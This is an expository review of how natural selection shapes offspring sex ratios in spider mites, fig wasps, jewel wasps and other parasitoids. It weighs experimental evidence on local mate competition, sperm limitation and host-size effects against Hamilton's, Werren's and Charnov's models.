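Species differ in many ways besides where they mate, so the most direct test is to impose different amounts of local mate competition on a single species and let it evolve. Macke and colleagues did this in 2011 with the two-spotted spider mite, keeping replicate lines from one population under three intensities of local mate competition for up to 54 generations. By the end, the average sex ratio in each regime matched the theoretical prediction, which is a demanding test of the theory. Because the lines had a common origin and the experimenters set the conditions, the result is much stronger evidence that selection produces the bias than any comparison between species is.

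Mite lines under constant, strict competition lost the ability to adjust their sex ratio to the number of foundresses, while lines under weaker competition kept it. Mites control their sex ratio less directly than wasps do. Larger eggs are more likely to be fertilised and so become female, and Macke, Magalhães and colleagues (2012) found in *Sex-ratio adjustment in response to local mate competition* that mothers change the sex ratio by changing egg size.

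In the 2011 experiment, mothers and daughters had lived on patches with the same number of foundresses before anyone measured the sex ratio, so either generation's experience could have been responsible. Duncan and colleagues separated the two effects, using mites from the same base population. Females produced similar sex ratios whether they were alone on a patch or in a group of 15, but females whose mothers had been alone had a smaller proportion of sons than females whose mothers had been in a group. This could make sense if conditions tend to persist from one generation to the next. Still, a biologist who assumed that a mite could respond to the neighbours around her would have made the wrong prediction for this population.

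A later selection experiment on the same species contradicted the theory's prediction. In *Consequences of population structure for sex allocation and sexual conflict*, Rodrigues, Torralba Sáez and colleagues (2021) kept mites in pairs of foundresses for 33 generations. In some lines both foundresses came from the same patch, and in others they came from different patches. Foundresses from the same patch are more closely related, so more of the males competing in the next generation are relatives, and mothers should have even fewer sons. Instead, these lines evolved a higher proportion of sons than the lines with pairs from different patches.

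However, the lines with paired neighbours were in poor condition. Four of the six died out during the experiment because the remaining females had no offspring or only sons. Haplodiploid females have only sons when mating or fertilisation fails, so low fertility in inbred lines may have raised the proportion of males without any change in what selection favoured. With only two surviving lines, the experiment can't rule out this explanation, and it can't be counted as support for the prediction.

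## Do fig wasps produce the predicted sex ratios?

Wild fig wasps largely fit the assumptions of Hamilton's model. A fig is a hollow ball lined with many tiny flowers. A mated female wasp, carrying pollen, squeezes in through a narrow opening at the tip, often losing her wings and part of her antennae. She pollinates the flowers and lays single eggs in many of them. Each larva grows in its own gall, a swelling that forms from the flower and feeds it. The males emerge first, chew holes in the galls that contain females, and mate with the females inside. The males then cut a tunnel through the wall of the fig, and the females leave with fresh pollen to look for another fig.

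Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, list the features that made these wasps a favourite test of the theory. The number of foundresses varies naturally from fig to fig. In many species the foundresses die inside the fig, so researchers can count them by opening it just before the young leave. Researchers can also cover young figs with mesh bags and control how many foundresses enter. Each larva has its own gall, so crowding probably does not starve fig wasp larvae as it can starve wasp larvae that share a fly pupa.

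Besides mating, sons dig the way out of the fig. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, a single male succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and four males succeed 89 per cent of the time. A lone foundress therefore needs more sons than mating alone would require, but no model gives the exact number, so the theory makes firm numerical predictions only for figs with two or more foundresses. Across 39 species, lone foundresses average 12 per cent sons.

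### The first comparisons with theory

Hamilton published a test in 1979, using the formula for wasps from the previous section. The formula predicted many more sons than he found. He concluded that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified".

Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, similarly found that the proportion of sons fell with more inbreeding and with more competition between related males, as the theory predicted, but was consistently lower than the existing models allowed. Frank went through the models' unrealistic assumptions one by one and derived new predictions, which came much closer to the data. Because he made these changes after seeing the data, the improved match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand would have been. Frank wrote that a close match would need further work.

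Foundress numbers vary from fig to fig, so Edward Allen Herre, also in 1985, based the correction for inbreeding on the average across all figs. Suppose half of all figs have one foundress and half have three, and every fig releases the same number of daughters. All matings in the one-foundress figs are between siblings, as are a third of those in the three-foundress figs, which makes two thirds overall. The inbreeding coefficient is then 1/3, and two mothers sharing a fig should have 20 per cent sons, compared with 25 per cent in a species with almost no inbreeding. Herre's data suggested that more inbred species do have fewer sons.

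Herre extended the work to thirteen species in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987) and found qualitative agreement with the theory in broods from one or two foundresses. He also argued that a species adjusts best in the situations it meets most often. Selection can improve a response only if the situation that calls for it occurs. If nearly every fig contains a single foundress, mothers almost never face three rivals, so selection rarely acts on how well they would respond. If Herre is right, strategic reasoning should predict well in a species' usual conditions and less well in rare ones.

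### Too many daughters

By 2000 some biologists were citing fig wasps as some of the most convincing evidence for the power of natural selection. Greeff and Kjellberg think this praise was exaggerated. They compiled 36 data sets on 25 species and compared the observed sex ratios with those Herre's version of the formula predicts.

The proportion of sons almost always rises with the number of foundresses, as predicted. It fell in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two foundresses, and in only one of the 25 that included figs with three. But broods usually contain fewer sons than predicted. With two foundresses, this was true of 16 of 24 species, and the average shortfall in the proportion of sons was 0.015. With three, it was true of 17 of 20 species, and the average shortfall was 0.043. In a brood of 200, that is about three fewer sons than predicted with two foundresses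 and nine fewer with three.

These errors are small by the standards of evolutionary biology, but they matter because they tend to be in the same direction. If the model were correct and the measurements were just noisy, about as many species would have too many sons as too few, so the model probably leaves out something that affects most fig wasps. The larger error with three foundresses is consistent with Herre's claim about rare situations, but other explanations would also account for it. Most of the studies also report averages for whole broods, so they can't show whether individual mothers follow the predicted strategy, a long-standing objection of the biologist Steven Orzack.

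### Sons first, daughters later

A fig wasp may be able to adjust her sex ratio to the number of rivals in a fig without counting them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, studied five species in Yunnan, China. They let one foundress into each fig, killed her with ether after one, two, four, six or eight hours, and counted the offspring that later emerged. Between 66 and 70 per cent of the offspring from the first hour were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for foundresses that lived out their natural lives. Mothers lay most of their sons early and then switch mainly to daughters.

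This order of laying changes the sex ratio whenever something cuts a mother's laying short. Suppose 14 of her first 20 eggs are sons, and one in 20 of the later eggs is a son.

- If she lays 200 eggs, she has 23 sons, or 11.5 per cent.
- If rivals take up flowers and she lays only 100, she has 18 sons, or 18 per cent.
- If she lays only 40, she has 15 sons, or 37.5 per cent.

The mother behaves the same way each time, but the proportion of sons rises with crowding, as the theory of local mate competition predicts. The same rule also shifts the sex ratio in the predicted direction when a mother arrives late or lays fewer eggs than her neighbour. A mother with a small share of the brood should have a larger proportion of sons, because they can mate with her neighbour's many daughters.

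Wang and colleagues tested the effect of crowding by letting foundresses into figs either all at once or a few at a time. Foundresses that entered together interfered with one another and laid fewer eggs. With seven or nine foundresses per fig, those that entered together also produced a higher proportion of sons, and the difference was clear in three of the four species compared. In another experiment, they put up to 70 foundresses into a single fig, and the proportion of sons reached 70 per cent, above the 50 per cent maximum in Hamilton's formula. A mother in such a crowded fig has time to lay little more than her first eggs, which are mostly male.

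Their conclusion that these wasps do not adjust their behaviour at all to the number of rivals goes too far, because Greeff and Kjellberg found that in about half the species studied, mothers sharing a fig each lay more sons, not just fewer daughters. These species include three of the five from Yunnan, although for most species Greeff and Kjellberg lacked the raw data to test the increase statistically. The best evidence comes from experiments on two other species, *Elisabethiella baijnathi* and *Blastophaga nipponica*. Researchers put foundresses together after making all but one unable to produce offspring, either by cutting off the egg-laying organ or by irradiation. The remaining mother had more sons than she would have had alone. In *Blastophaga nipponica*, the first foundress responded to a second that entered within half an hour of her, but not to one that entered four hours later.

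Selection may still have shaped a simple rule. Wild wasps hardly ever meet conditions like those in the figs with 70 foundresses, so selection could not have prepared them for that. Three groups of fig wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago all lay sons first, while many other wasps lay daughters first. Greeff and Kjellberg take this as a sign that the rule may be an adaptation. They suggest studying how steeply the chance of a son falls from the first egg to the last, because selection may act on that steepness and not directly on the sex ratio. It is still unknown how much of the variation in steepness is adaptive.

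### What precision is worth

A crude rule could persist if a better one would bring little extra fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated the gains for a population with an inbreeding coefficient of 0.2. If everyone else produces half sons, a lone foundress who produces only 10 per cent sons gains 80 per cent in fitness, because her success depends on how many daughters leave the fig, and she has 90 per hundred eggs while the others have 50. Even a fixed ratio of 3/14, which is the best ratio for two foundresses, gains her 57 per cent. A foundress who shares the fig with one other mother gains 23 per cent from the same ratio.

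Adjusting to the number of rivals benefits a mother much less once the population is biased towards daughters. If sons make up 3/14 of every mother's brood, however many rivals she has, then by the equation that Greeff and Kjellberg used, a lone foundress who reduces her share of sons to 10 per cent still gains a substantial further 15 per cent. But a mother with three rivals who increases her share to the predicted 32 per cent gains only about 5 per cent, and with two rivals the gain is about 2 per cent.

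Small departures from the best sex ratio barely reduce a mother's fitness. If two mothers lay 210 eggs each and one has the ideal 45 sons, the other can have anywhere from 42 to 48 and lose no more than a thousandth of her fitness. The average shortfall that Greeff and Kjellberg found with three foundresses reduces a mother's fitness by less than 1 per cent.

Weak selection does not fully explain why most species produce fewer sons than predicted. In populations as large as those of fig wasps, selection should be able to remove a strategy that reduces fitness by as little as one part in ten thousand, if conditions stay the same. But the best number of sons changes whenever a neighbour lays more or fewer eggs than usual, so sex ratios should scatter somewhat around the prediction. Scatter alone, though, would not give most species too many daughters.

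Greeff and Newman (2010) came closer than most to testing individual mothers. They used genetic markers to tell apart the offspring of different *Platyscapa awekei* foundresses in the same fig. A model in which each mother responds to both her own number of eggs and her rival's explained the data 36 times better than one in which she responds only to her own. A simple sons-first rule would not fully explain this result. But mothers with many eggs had too few sons, and these errors reduced fitness by a median of about 1 per cent.

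### Errors in the counts

Some of the mismatch between predicted and observed sex ratios may come from measurement error. The predicted ratio depends on how many mothers contributed to a brood, and counting dead foundresses can overestimate or underestimate that number.

In some species, foundresses leave the fig after laying, so counting the bodies inside underestimates the number of mothers. A biologist who finds one body in a fig that two mothers used might expect fewer sons than the theory predicts for two, and the observed proportion of sons would look too high. Since it usually looks too low, uncounted foundresses can't explain the shortfall, and correcting for them would make it larger.

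Fighting between foundresses has the opposite effect, favoring fewer sons. Herre and colleagues noted in a 1997 review that, ironically, Hamilton's own data, from *Pegoscapus aerumnosus*, seemed to fit his predictions worst. Foundresses of this species fight, sometimes to the death, and some of the bodies Hamilton counted may have belonged to wasps that had laid few eggs or none. If so, the surviving mothers faced less competition than he assumed, and his theory would predict fewer sons.

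A count can also be too high if the foundresses belong to different species that look alike. Their young do not interbreed, so when two such mothers share a fig, each mother's young mate only among themselves. A researcher who mistook the mothers for one species would expect about 21 per cent sons from each, when the theory predicts far fewer. Molbo, Machado and colleagues (2003), in *Cryptic species of fig pollinating wasps*, used genetic markers to separate such species, and the observed sex ratios then fitted the predictions significantly better.

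Deaths among larvae can also make the adult sex ratio differ from that of the eggs, and they are harder to correct for. Empty galls suggest that losses range from under 1 per cent in one species to more than half in some figs of another. Losses that fall equally on both sexes leave the average sex ratio unchanged, but Li, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Selective resource allocation may promote a sex ratio in pollinator fig wasps*, estimated that about 23 per cent of male larvae die in *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, compared with less than 7 per cent of females. They suggest that the tree may send fewer resources to males, which do not carry its pollen. If mothers laid exactly 25 per cent sons, losses of 23 and 7 per cent would leave 21.6 per cent among the adults. This difference of 3.4 percentage points is larger than the average shortfall with two foundresses and accounts for most of the average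 shortfall with three. But in *Ceratosolen arabicus* females die more often than males, and nobody knows which pattern is more common.

Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven possible explanations for the surplus of daughters and dismiss only four as unlikely. With so many to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find one that fits a particular species. Each explanation therefore needs its own test, such as measuring the deaths of male and female larvae, before it can count as support for the theory.

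### Responding to the wrong species

The African sycamore fig provides a test in which the wasps themselves may mistake one species for another. *Ceratosolen arabicus* pollinates the figs, while *Ceratosolen galili*, which descends from pollinators, lays its eggs in them without pollinating. A foundress should ignore foundresses of the other species when she sets her sex ratio, because their sons will not compete with hers for mates and their daughters will not mate with her sons.

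Pentz (2020), in *Adaptive and maladaptive sex ratios in a pollinating fig wasp*, put different numbers of *C. galili* foundresses into figs, sometimes together with *C. arabicus*. *C. galili* mothers laid more sons when a second *C. galili* was present. The fig still had room for all their eggs, so this was a change in behaviour, not an effect of crowding. With three foundresses the fig filled up, and crowding also raised the proportion of sons. These results fit the theory, but *C. galili* mothers also laid more sons when *C. arabicus* was present, which the theory predicts they should not do.

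*C. arabicus* makes the same mistake when it shares a fig with *C. galili*. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, analysed 20 figs with one *C. arabicus* foundress each. The foundress was alone in seven figs, shared six with a distantly related wasp, *Sycophaga sycomori*, and shared seven with *C. galili*. The proportion of sons was 10 per cent when she was alone, 16 per cent with *Sycophaga* and 25 per cent with *C. galili*. *Sycophaga* acted mainly by taking up flowers, so the mother had fewer daughters. *C. galili* also took up flowers, but it caused her to lay more sons as well.

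A mother had 39 per cent fewer daughters when *C. galili* was present than when she was alone. Greeff and colleagues attribute 27 percentage points of this to competition for flowers and 12 to the wrong sex ratio. The sample is small, and the figure of 12 depends on the assumption that lone mothers choose the best ratio, but the effect on the sex ratio is too large to be explained by chance.

This fits poorly with the claim that species adjust well to conditions they often meet. In a survey of 853 figs containing *C. arabicus* in South Africa's Kruger National Park, about 15 per cent also contained *C. galili*. The two have shared this fig species for at least 750 generations, probably many more, and a 12 per cent loss of fitness creates strong selection. Greeff and colleagues think that the foundresses cannot tell the two species apart, perhaps because part of their antennae breaks off as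 they enter the fig. If so, a mother responds in the same way to foundresses of either species, and selection can improve only the average result of that response. Adding sons may still increase her fitness on average, since 47 per cent of the *C. arabicus* foundresses in the survey shared their figs only with their own species.

A biologist could probably improve the prediction by assuming that the wasp detects another foundress but not her species. Before these experiments, however, there was little reason to prefer that assumption to the assumption that she can also recognize the species. The same doubt applies to some earlier successes. Greeff and colleagues argue that the adjustment recorded in *Pegoscapus gemellus*, which turned out to be two hidden species, may also have been a mistaken response to foundresses of the other species. They call Molbo and colleagues' claim of even greater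 precision misleading.

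## What do jewel wasp mothers respond to, and how precisely?

The jewel wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, is much easier to study than fig wasps, because biologists can rarely see what a wasp meets inside a fig and have to infer it from the dead foundresses and the brood. The jewel wasp is a parasitoid a few millimetres long. The female lays 20 to 50 eggs on the pupa of a blowfly or a similar fly, often in a bird's nest, but she will also lay in a glass tube, with whatever hosts and companions an experimenter gives her. Her offspring emerge after about two weeks, sons first. The sons' wings are too small for flight, so they stay near the host and compete for the females as they emerge. Most females mate once and then fly away to look for new hosts.

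Females prefer fresh hosts but sometimes lay on a pupa that already carries another jewel wasp's eggs (superparasitism). If the second batch is laid within about two days of the first, it develops faster than usual and the two broods emerge together. The second mother's sons can then mate with the first mother's daughters as well as with their own sisters. She may therefore do better by producing many sons, whereas a mother who has a host to herself needs only enough to mate with her own daughters.

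### The best reply to another mother's eggs

The biologist John Werren calculated in 1980 how many sons the second mother should have. Suppose that a fraction x1 of the first mother's eggs are sons, and that the second mother lays T eggs for each of the first's. Let m be the second mother's sons, also counted per egg of the first mother. The host then produces x1 + m males and 1 + T − x1 − m females. If we add up the second mother's daughters and her sons' matings, as in Hamilton's model, her fitness is

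W = (T − m) + [m/(x1 + m)] × (1 + T − x1 − m),

which simplifies to

W = T − 2m + m(1 + T)/(x1 + m).

Fitness is highest where one more son adds as much to the last term as he takes away through the −2m, so that x1(1 + T)/(x1 + m)² = 2. Solving for m and dividing by T gives the best proportion of sons for the second mother:

x2 = [√(x1(1 + T)/2) − x1]/T.

If 10 per cent of the first mother's eggs are sons, a second mother who lays just as many eggs should have 22 per cent sons. If she lays a quarter as many, she should have 60 per cent. If she lays a tenth as many, the formula gives a number above 1, which means that all her eggs should be sons. (Inbreeding would lower these figures somewhat, for the reason that it lowers Hamilton's.)

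A second mother with a small clutch does better with many sons, because the first mother's daughters already provide most of the mates. Suppose the first mother lays 4 sons and 36 daughters, and the second lays 10 eggs. If the second mother also has 10 per cent sons, she has one son and nine daughters. Her son gets a fifth of the 45 matings, so she scores 18 (nine daughters plus nine matings). If she has six sons and four daughters, her sons get six tenths of the 40 matings, and she scores 28 (four daughters plus 24 matings).

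To test the formula, Werren let females lay on the same hosts one after another. The females came from strains with different eye colours, so he could tell the second mother's offspring from the first's. Second mothers had a higher proportion of sons when their clutches were small relative to the first mother's, and the trend followed the predicted curve. The University of Maryland's *Parasitoid Sex Ratios*, a class exercise modelled on this experiment, gives 5 to 25 per cent sons for lone mothers and up to 100 per cent for second mothers.

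The trend is better evidence than a simple rise in sons on used hosts would be, because the formula predicts how the rise should depend on relative clutch size. But the proportion of sons in individual broods varied widely around the curve, even among mothers in similar situations. Weak selection could explain much of this variation. In the example above, the second mother can have anywhere from four to eight sons and lose less than 4 per cent of her fitness. Werren's data are much stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the idea that each mother produces the best sex ratio for her own situation.

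### What can a mother detect?

To use the formula exactly, a second mother would have to know how many eggs the first one laid and how many of those were male. Jewel wasps seem unable to tell the sex of another female's eggs, as Hamilton expected, but this does them little harm, because the best proportion of sons depends much more on the number of eggs than on their sex. For example, a second mother who lays a quarter as many eggs as the first should have between 51 and 63 per cent sons if the first mother's proportion is anywhere between 5 and 25 per cent.

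Jewel wasp mothers who share a patch respond more to the eggs other females have laid than to the females themselves, even when all the females are laying at the same time. A female who probes a host early will therefore find fewer signs of competition than one who probes it later, which may explain some of the variation among mothers in the same group.

Eggs on a neighbouring host matter too. In *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005) considered a second mother who finds one parasitised pupa and one fresh one. If she lays on the fresh pupa, her brood will emerge later than the first mother's. Most of the first mother's daughters will have left by then, but some of her sons will have stayed to compete for the new females. The second mother's sons will therefore compete with them as well as with one another, so an extra son is worth more than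 if she had the patch to herself. If she lays on both pupae, she should put only daughters on the fresh one and her sons on the parasitised one, where they will emerge in time to mate with females from both.

Shuker and colleagues first checked that males behave as the model assumes, using eye colour to work out which males had mated with each of more than 1,100 females. When one brood emerged two or three days before the other, the females in the earlier brood mated only with males from their own host. Males also tended to stay near a pupa that females were about to emerge from, but not one that contained only males, though nobody knows how they tell the difference.

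They then gave 140 mothers two pupae each, either both fresh, both parasitised, or one of each. As predicted, mothers laid a higher proportion of sons on a fresh pupa when the other pupa was parasitised. The proportion was higher still when both pupae were parasitised. Clutch size did not explain these differences, so jewel wasps do not simply lay a fixed number of sons and then as many daughters as they have room for, which is close to what some fig wasps do.

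The model correctly predicted the direction of the mothers' response but not its size. It predicted 14 per cent sons for mothers who laid only on the fresh pupa of a mixed pair, but they had 25.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 23.7 to 27.6). It also predicted that mothers who used both pupae would put no sons on the fresh one, but they put some there. Shuker and colleagues suggest that they may have measured the males' mating success inaccurately, or that the mothers may have known too little about the first clutch. The model also takes host choice and clutch size as given, whereas a real mother has to decide these and the sex ratio together while she is still finding out what is on the patch.

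Another result fits Werren's formula less well. On parasitised pupae, the relative size of the two clutches had no significant effect on the second mother's sex ratio, and the absolute size of the first clutch had only a weak one. The method may have hidden part of the relationship. Shuker and colleagues left out every mother who had no daughters, in case she had never mated. This precaution was sensible, but it would also have removed any mother who had only sons because her clutch was very small, as the formula predicts.

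Wild broods fit the formula better. *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps* (Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues, 2008) used genetic markers to work out which mothers had laid on which hosts. A mother's proportion of sons on a host reflected her share of the eggs on that host. It did not depend directly on the number of mothers on the patch, her share of all the eggs there, or how closely she was related to her mate or to the other mothers. The test is demanding because it concerns individual mothers in natural conditions and includes several other cues they might have used. But it tests only which variable matters, and sex ratios could follow the right variable without matching the predicted values.

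A mother who considers only the host she is standing on ignores males from other hosts, even though they may compete with her sons. That could be a reasonable rule in the wild. Shuker and colleagues mention field collections showing that wasps from a single bird's nest may emerge over more than ten days, so many of the males on a patch will hardly compete with each other, although males from the same host nearly always will.

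### Mothers who mated with their brothers

The clearest failure of jewel wasp mothers is that they do not respond to how closely related they are to their mates. In theory, because of inbreeding, a mother sharing a patch with one other should have 18 per cent sons if she mated with her brother and 46 per cent if she mated with a stranger. In early experiments with two mothers to a patch, jewel wasps made no such adjustment.

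Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, repeated the test with five mothers to a patch, where the prediction is more extreme. If a fifth of all matings are between siblings, mothers who mated with a brother should have no sons, and half of the other mothers' offspring should be sons. They put each group of eight sisters with two males, which were either their brothers from the same host, their brothers from a different host, or unrelated males from another strain. One female from each group then laid eggs alongside four females of a red-eyed strain, whose offspring were easy to tell apart from hers.

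The clutches of 373 females showed no effect of relatedness. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of less than four percentage points, and theory predicted fifty. When Shuker and colleagues combined this experiment with the earlier ones, they had ten tests, and the average effect was still indistinguishable from zero. The strain a female came from made much more difference than her mate did. One strain averaged 42 per cent sons and the other 30, on either side of the 38 per cent that the standard formula for wasps gives for five mothers. (Steven Orzack had earlier found genetic differences of this kind.)

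The females may be unable to recognise a brother, although cues from the host could in principle help them. In nature, a male from the same host is quite likely to be a brother, and another parasitoid, *Bracon hebetor*, uses host cues to avoid mating with its brood-mates. Jewel wasps, however, laid the same sex ratio whether the brothers came from their own host or another.

Shuker and colleagues also suggest that mothers may do well to ignore such cues, because males have an interest in misleading them. A male passes on his genes only through daughters, so any male would gain if his mate took him for her brother and had fewer sons. Selection would then favour males who seem related to their mates whether or not they are, and a mother who relied on these cues would often have too few sons. When they proposed this, nobody had yet modelled it. If females cannot recognise their brothers, the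 earlier model wrongly assumed that they can, whereas if males would mislead them, it left out the males' interest in the sex ratio.

### How a mother controls fertilisation

Some departures from the predicted ratio would remain even if a mother knew everything about her patch. She would still have to release sperm onto some eggs and withhold it from others, and her body limits how well she can do this.

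A jewel wasp mother stores sperm in a small capsule with a narrow duct. A muscle attached on both sides of a bend in the duct can straighten it, which may let a few sperm through, but the capsule has no muscle to push them out. Jones and Mallon (2020), in *Evidence of capacitation in the parasitoid wasp, Nasonia vitripennis*, propose that the mother instead activates the sperm chemically, so that they swim out when the duct opens. They found that egg-laying females change the activity of genes involved in transporting cholesterol and calcium, and changes in both help prepare mammalian sperm for fertilisation. This is suggestive, but the data came from whole wasps, so the genes could be doing other jobs elsewhere in the body.

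A mother can also run short of sperm. In *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) gave each of twelve mated females six hosts in succession, one every day or every two days. The proportion of sons rose from host to host, although the hosts were all fresh and the females were always alone. The number of offspring per host did not fall, so the females were not running out of eggs. The females that had produced the most offspring overall also had the highest proportion of sons on their last host. The sample was small and came from one laboratory strain, but the pattern is what we would expect if each daughter uses up sperm that the mother cannot replace.

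Mothers that have run out of sperm can lay only sons, so a biologist who saw only their later broods might conclude that they were responding to competitors. Holditch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 18 per cent of wild females have no sperm left. If 18 per cent of mothers laid only sons and the rest laid 10 per cent sons, in clutches of equal size, 26 per cent of all offspring would be sons, even though every mother with sperm was behaving like a lone foundress.

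Males can disrupt sex allocation while a mother is laying. Boulton and Shuker (2015), in *A sex allocation cost to polyandry in a parasitoid wasp*, gave mated females six hosts for a day, either alone or with five males. Females alone had about 10 per cent sons, and those with males had about 30 per cent. Both groups had the same total number of offspring, so the harassed mothers had about 22 per cent fewer daughters. If no other female lays on the same hosts, a mother's sons can mate only with their sisters, so her fitness falls by roughly the same proportion.

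These mothers do not seem to have treated the males as a sign of competition. Physical disturbance during laying can alter the sex ratio by itself, and extra matings appear to interfere with the use of stored sperm. Males normally court a female again after mating, which makes her less willing to mate a second time. When Boulton and Shuker prevented this courtship, 81 per cent of the females accepted the first male to court them the next day, compared with 42 per cent of the others, and they also had more sons when harassed. The extra sons also reduce the males' reproductive success, since males father only daughters. But wild females mostly mate only once, so selection may have had little opportunity to make fertilisation reliable when many males are present.

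Several teams have looked for genes whose activity changes when a mother adjusts her sex ratio. Cook, Trivedi and colleagues (2015), in *Oviposition but Not Sex Allocation Is Associated with Transcriptomic Changes in Females*, measured gene activity in 420 females, kept alone or in groups of ten, with no hosts, fresh hosts or parasitised hosts. Of 12,230 genes, 1,359 changed in activity when females had hosts to lay on. None differed in activity between females given fresh hosts and those given parasitised hosts, or between lone females and those in groups, although both host type and grouping affect the proportion of sons.

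A change confined to the brain might not show up in a whole wasp, so Cook, Boulton and colleagues (*Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation*, 2018) examined only the heads of females that had laid eggs alone, with four others or with nine others. The females had more sons in larger groups, as expected, but the researchers again found no gene whose activity clearly differed. Jones and Mallon reanalysed both sets of data to see whether the wasps were instead making different versions of the same gene products, and found no convincing evidence of that either.

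So a mother probably does not change her sex ratio by turning genes up or down over a few hours. This is not very surprising, because she lays both sons and daughters during those hours, whatever her circumstances, and has to control fertilisation egg by egg. Nerves and muscles can do that without any change in gene activity. Cook and colleagues recommend looking at the nervous system next. They point out that neonicotinoids, insecticides that interfere with signals between nerve cells, disrupt sex allocation in jewel wasps. One of them, imidacloprid, makes mothers worse at using the cues on parasitised hosts. This makes it harder to separate a limit on information from a limit on machinery, since a mother might detect the eggs and still fail to act on them.

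Genes still affect the sex ratio, even without a switch. Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, compared lone mothers from 25 inbred lines and attributed about 11 per cent of the variation in sex ratio to genetic differences. In humans the corresponding figure is close to zero. The clearest association was with a cluster of variants on one chromosome. The wasps tend to inherit these variants together, so it is hard to tell which of the nine nearby genes is responsible. One of the nine is a counterpart of a human gene that is active in sperm tails. Pannebakker and colleagues suggest that some lines may have more sons because their males' sperm are poorer at fertilising eggs. If so, part of the variation that looks like the mother's choice would come from her mate.

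Weaker signals for sex ratio were also scattered across the genome, some in regions that seem to affect clutch size too. If the same variants influence both traits, selection for a better sex ratio will also change the number of eggs a mother lays, and neither trait may reach its best value.

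## Do host size and the presence of helpers change which sex a mother produces?

A mother may favour one sex because brothers compete with each other, but also because sons and daughters gain different amounts from the same surroundings. In the second case, a mother who can judge the surroundings should produce whichever sex gains more from them. Biologists have tested this idea mainly on wasps whose hosts vary in size and on birds whose grown offspring stay at home and help raise the next brood.

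### Small hosts for sons, large hosts for daughters

Many parasitoids lay a single egg on each host, so host size limits how large the young wasp can grow. A large female can usually lay more eggs than a small one, while a small male may still mate. In 1979 the biologist Eric Charnov modeled this difference and predicted that if host size affects a daughter's reproduction more than a son's, mothers should lay female eggs on large hosts and male eggs on small ones.

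Most parasitoids lay a larger share of daughters on larger hosts, as King and Napoleon note in *Using effects of parasitoid size on fitness*. But this pattern only weakly supports the model, because it would also appear if female larvae tended to starve on small hosts. The model also predicts, less obviously, that a host counts as large only in comparison with the other hosts available.

Suppose host size makes no difference to sons, but a daughter lays 10 eggs if she grows up on a small host, 20 on a medium one and 30 on a large one. Suppose also that the population is large, mating is random, and half the hosts are small and half are medium. If mothers put sons on the small hosts and daughters on the medium ones, each son can expect one mate, who will lay 20 eggs. A daughter on a small host would lay only 10, so a mother does better to put a son there. On a medium host, a son and a daughter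 are worth the same, but if more mothers put sons there, males would outnumber females and daughters would be worth more.

Now suppose half the hosts are medium and half are large. If the daughters are on the large hosts, each son will have, on average, one mate who lays 30 eggs, while a daughter on a medium host would lay only 20. Mothers should now put sons on the medium hosts, although those hosts haven't changed. Neither starvation nor a fixed rule about size would produce this reversal.

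Charnov and colleagues tested the prediction in 1981 on *Lariophagus distinguendus*, a wasp that attacks weevil larvae inside grains of wheat. Mothers laid a higher proportion of sons on hosts of a given size when the other hosts were larger than when they were smaller. *Catolaccus grandis*, which attacks the boll weevil, also judges hosts by comparing them with others it has met.

A third wasp, *Heterospilus prosopidis*, did not. In *Sex Ratio and Host Size in a Parasitoid Wasp*, Jones (1982) gave females bean weevil larvae of different ages, since older larvae are larger. Daughters raised on 15-day-old hosts had 21 times as many offspring as daughters raised on 11-day-old hosts. Jones estimated the gain for sons at about 15 times, including a rough allowance for the larger males' longer lives. Mothers laid mostly male eggs on the younger hosts, and the death rates gave no sign that deaths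 among female larvae explained the excess of sons.

Jones then varied the mix of hosts. When most hosts are small, the model predicts that mothers will put only daughters on the large ones. When most are large, nearly half the eggs on large hosts should be sons, since males would otherwise be scarce. The observed proportion of sons on large hosts stayed between 22 and 43 per cent, with no steady trend. In another test, mothers laid 32 per cent sons on 15-day-old hosts when the alternative was 11-day-old hosts, and 33 per cent when it was 19-day-old hosts. Jones counted this as a second failure of the model, but the test was not fair because the older hosts were not better for daughters. Daughters from 19-day-old hosts had slightly fewer offspring than those from 15-day-old hosts.

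Jones suggested that selection had fitted a fixed rule to the average host sizes the species meets over many generations. Only wasps whose hosts vary a lot in size from one generation to the next would benefit from adjusting to the hosts around them. This is plausible because the value of a son depends on what the whole population is doing. A mother who finds mostly small hosts should change her behaviour only if other mothers are probably finding the same. A two-year field study by Beltrá, Pekas and colleagues (2017) found another fixed rule in a wasp that attacks scale insects. Mothers laid daughters on hosts above a certain size, as Charnov's model predicts, but that size did not depend on which other hosts were available.

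Host quality and local mate competition can both affect which sex the same mother produces. In *Mixed sex allocation strategies in a parasitoid wasp*, Mayhew and Godfray describe how *Laelius pedatus* lays a single son on the smallest hosts and a single daughter on slightly larger ones. On still larger hosts it lays several eggs, nearly always one son and the rest daughters. Neither theory alone correctly predicts all of this wasp's broods.

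### Offspring that stay at home

In many birds and mammals, one sex tends to leave home while the other stays. Competition among those that stay favours parents who produce fewer of them, as in the primates mentioned earlier. Biologists call this local resource competition. Anne Clark proposed it in 1978 to explain an excess of sons in one of those primates, the thick-tailed bushbaby. The bushbabies are more an example of the idea than a test of it, because the excess was already known.

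If the offspring that stay help their parents raise later young, the prediction reverses, and parents should produce more of the helping sex. Parents have the most to gain from this when they have no helpers. When they already have several, another one may eat more than it contributes.

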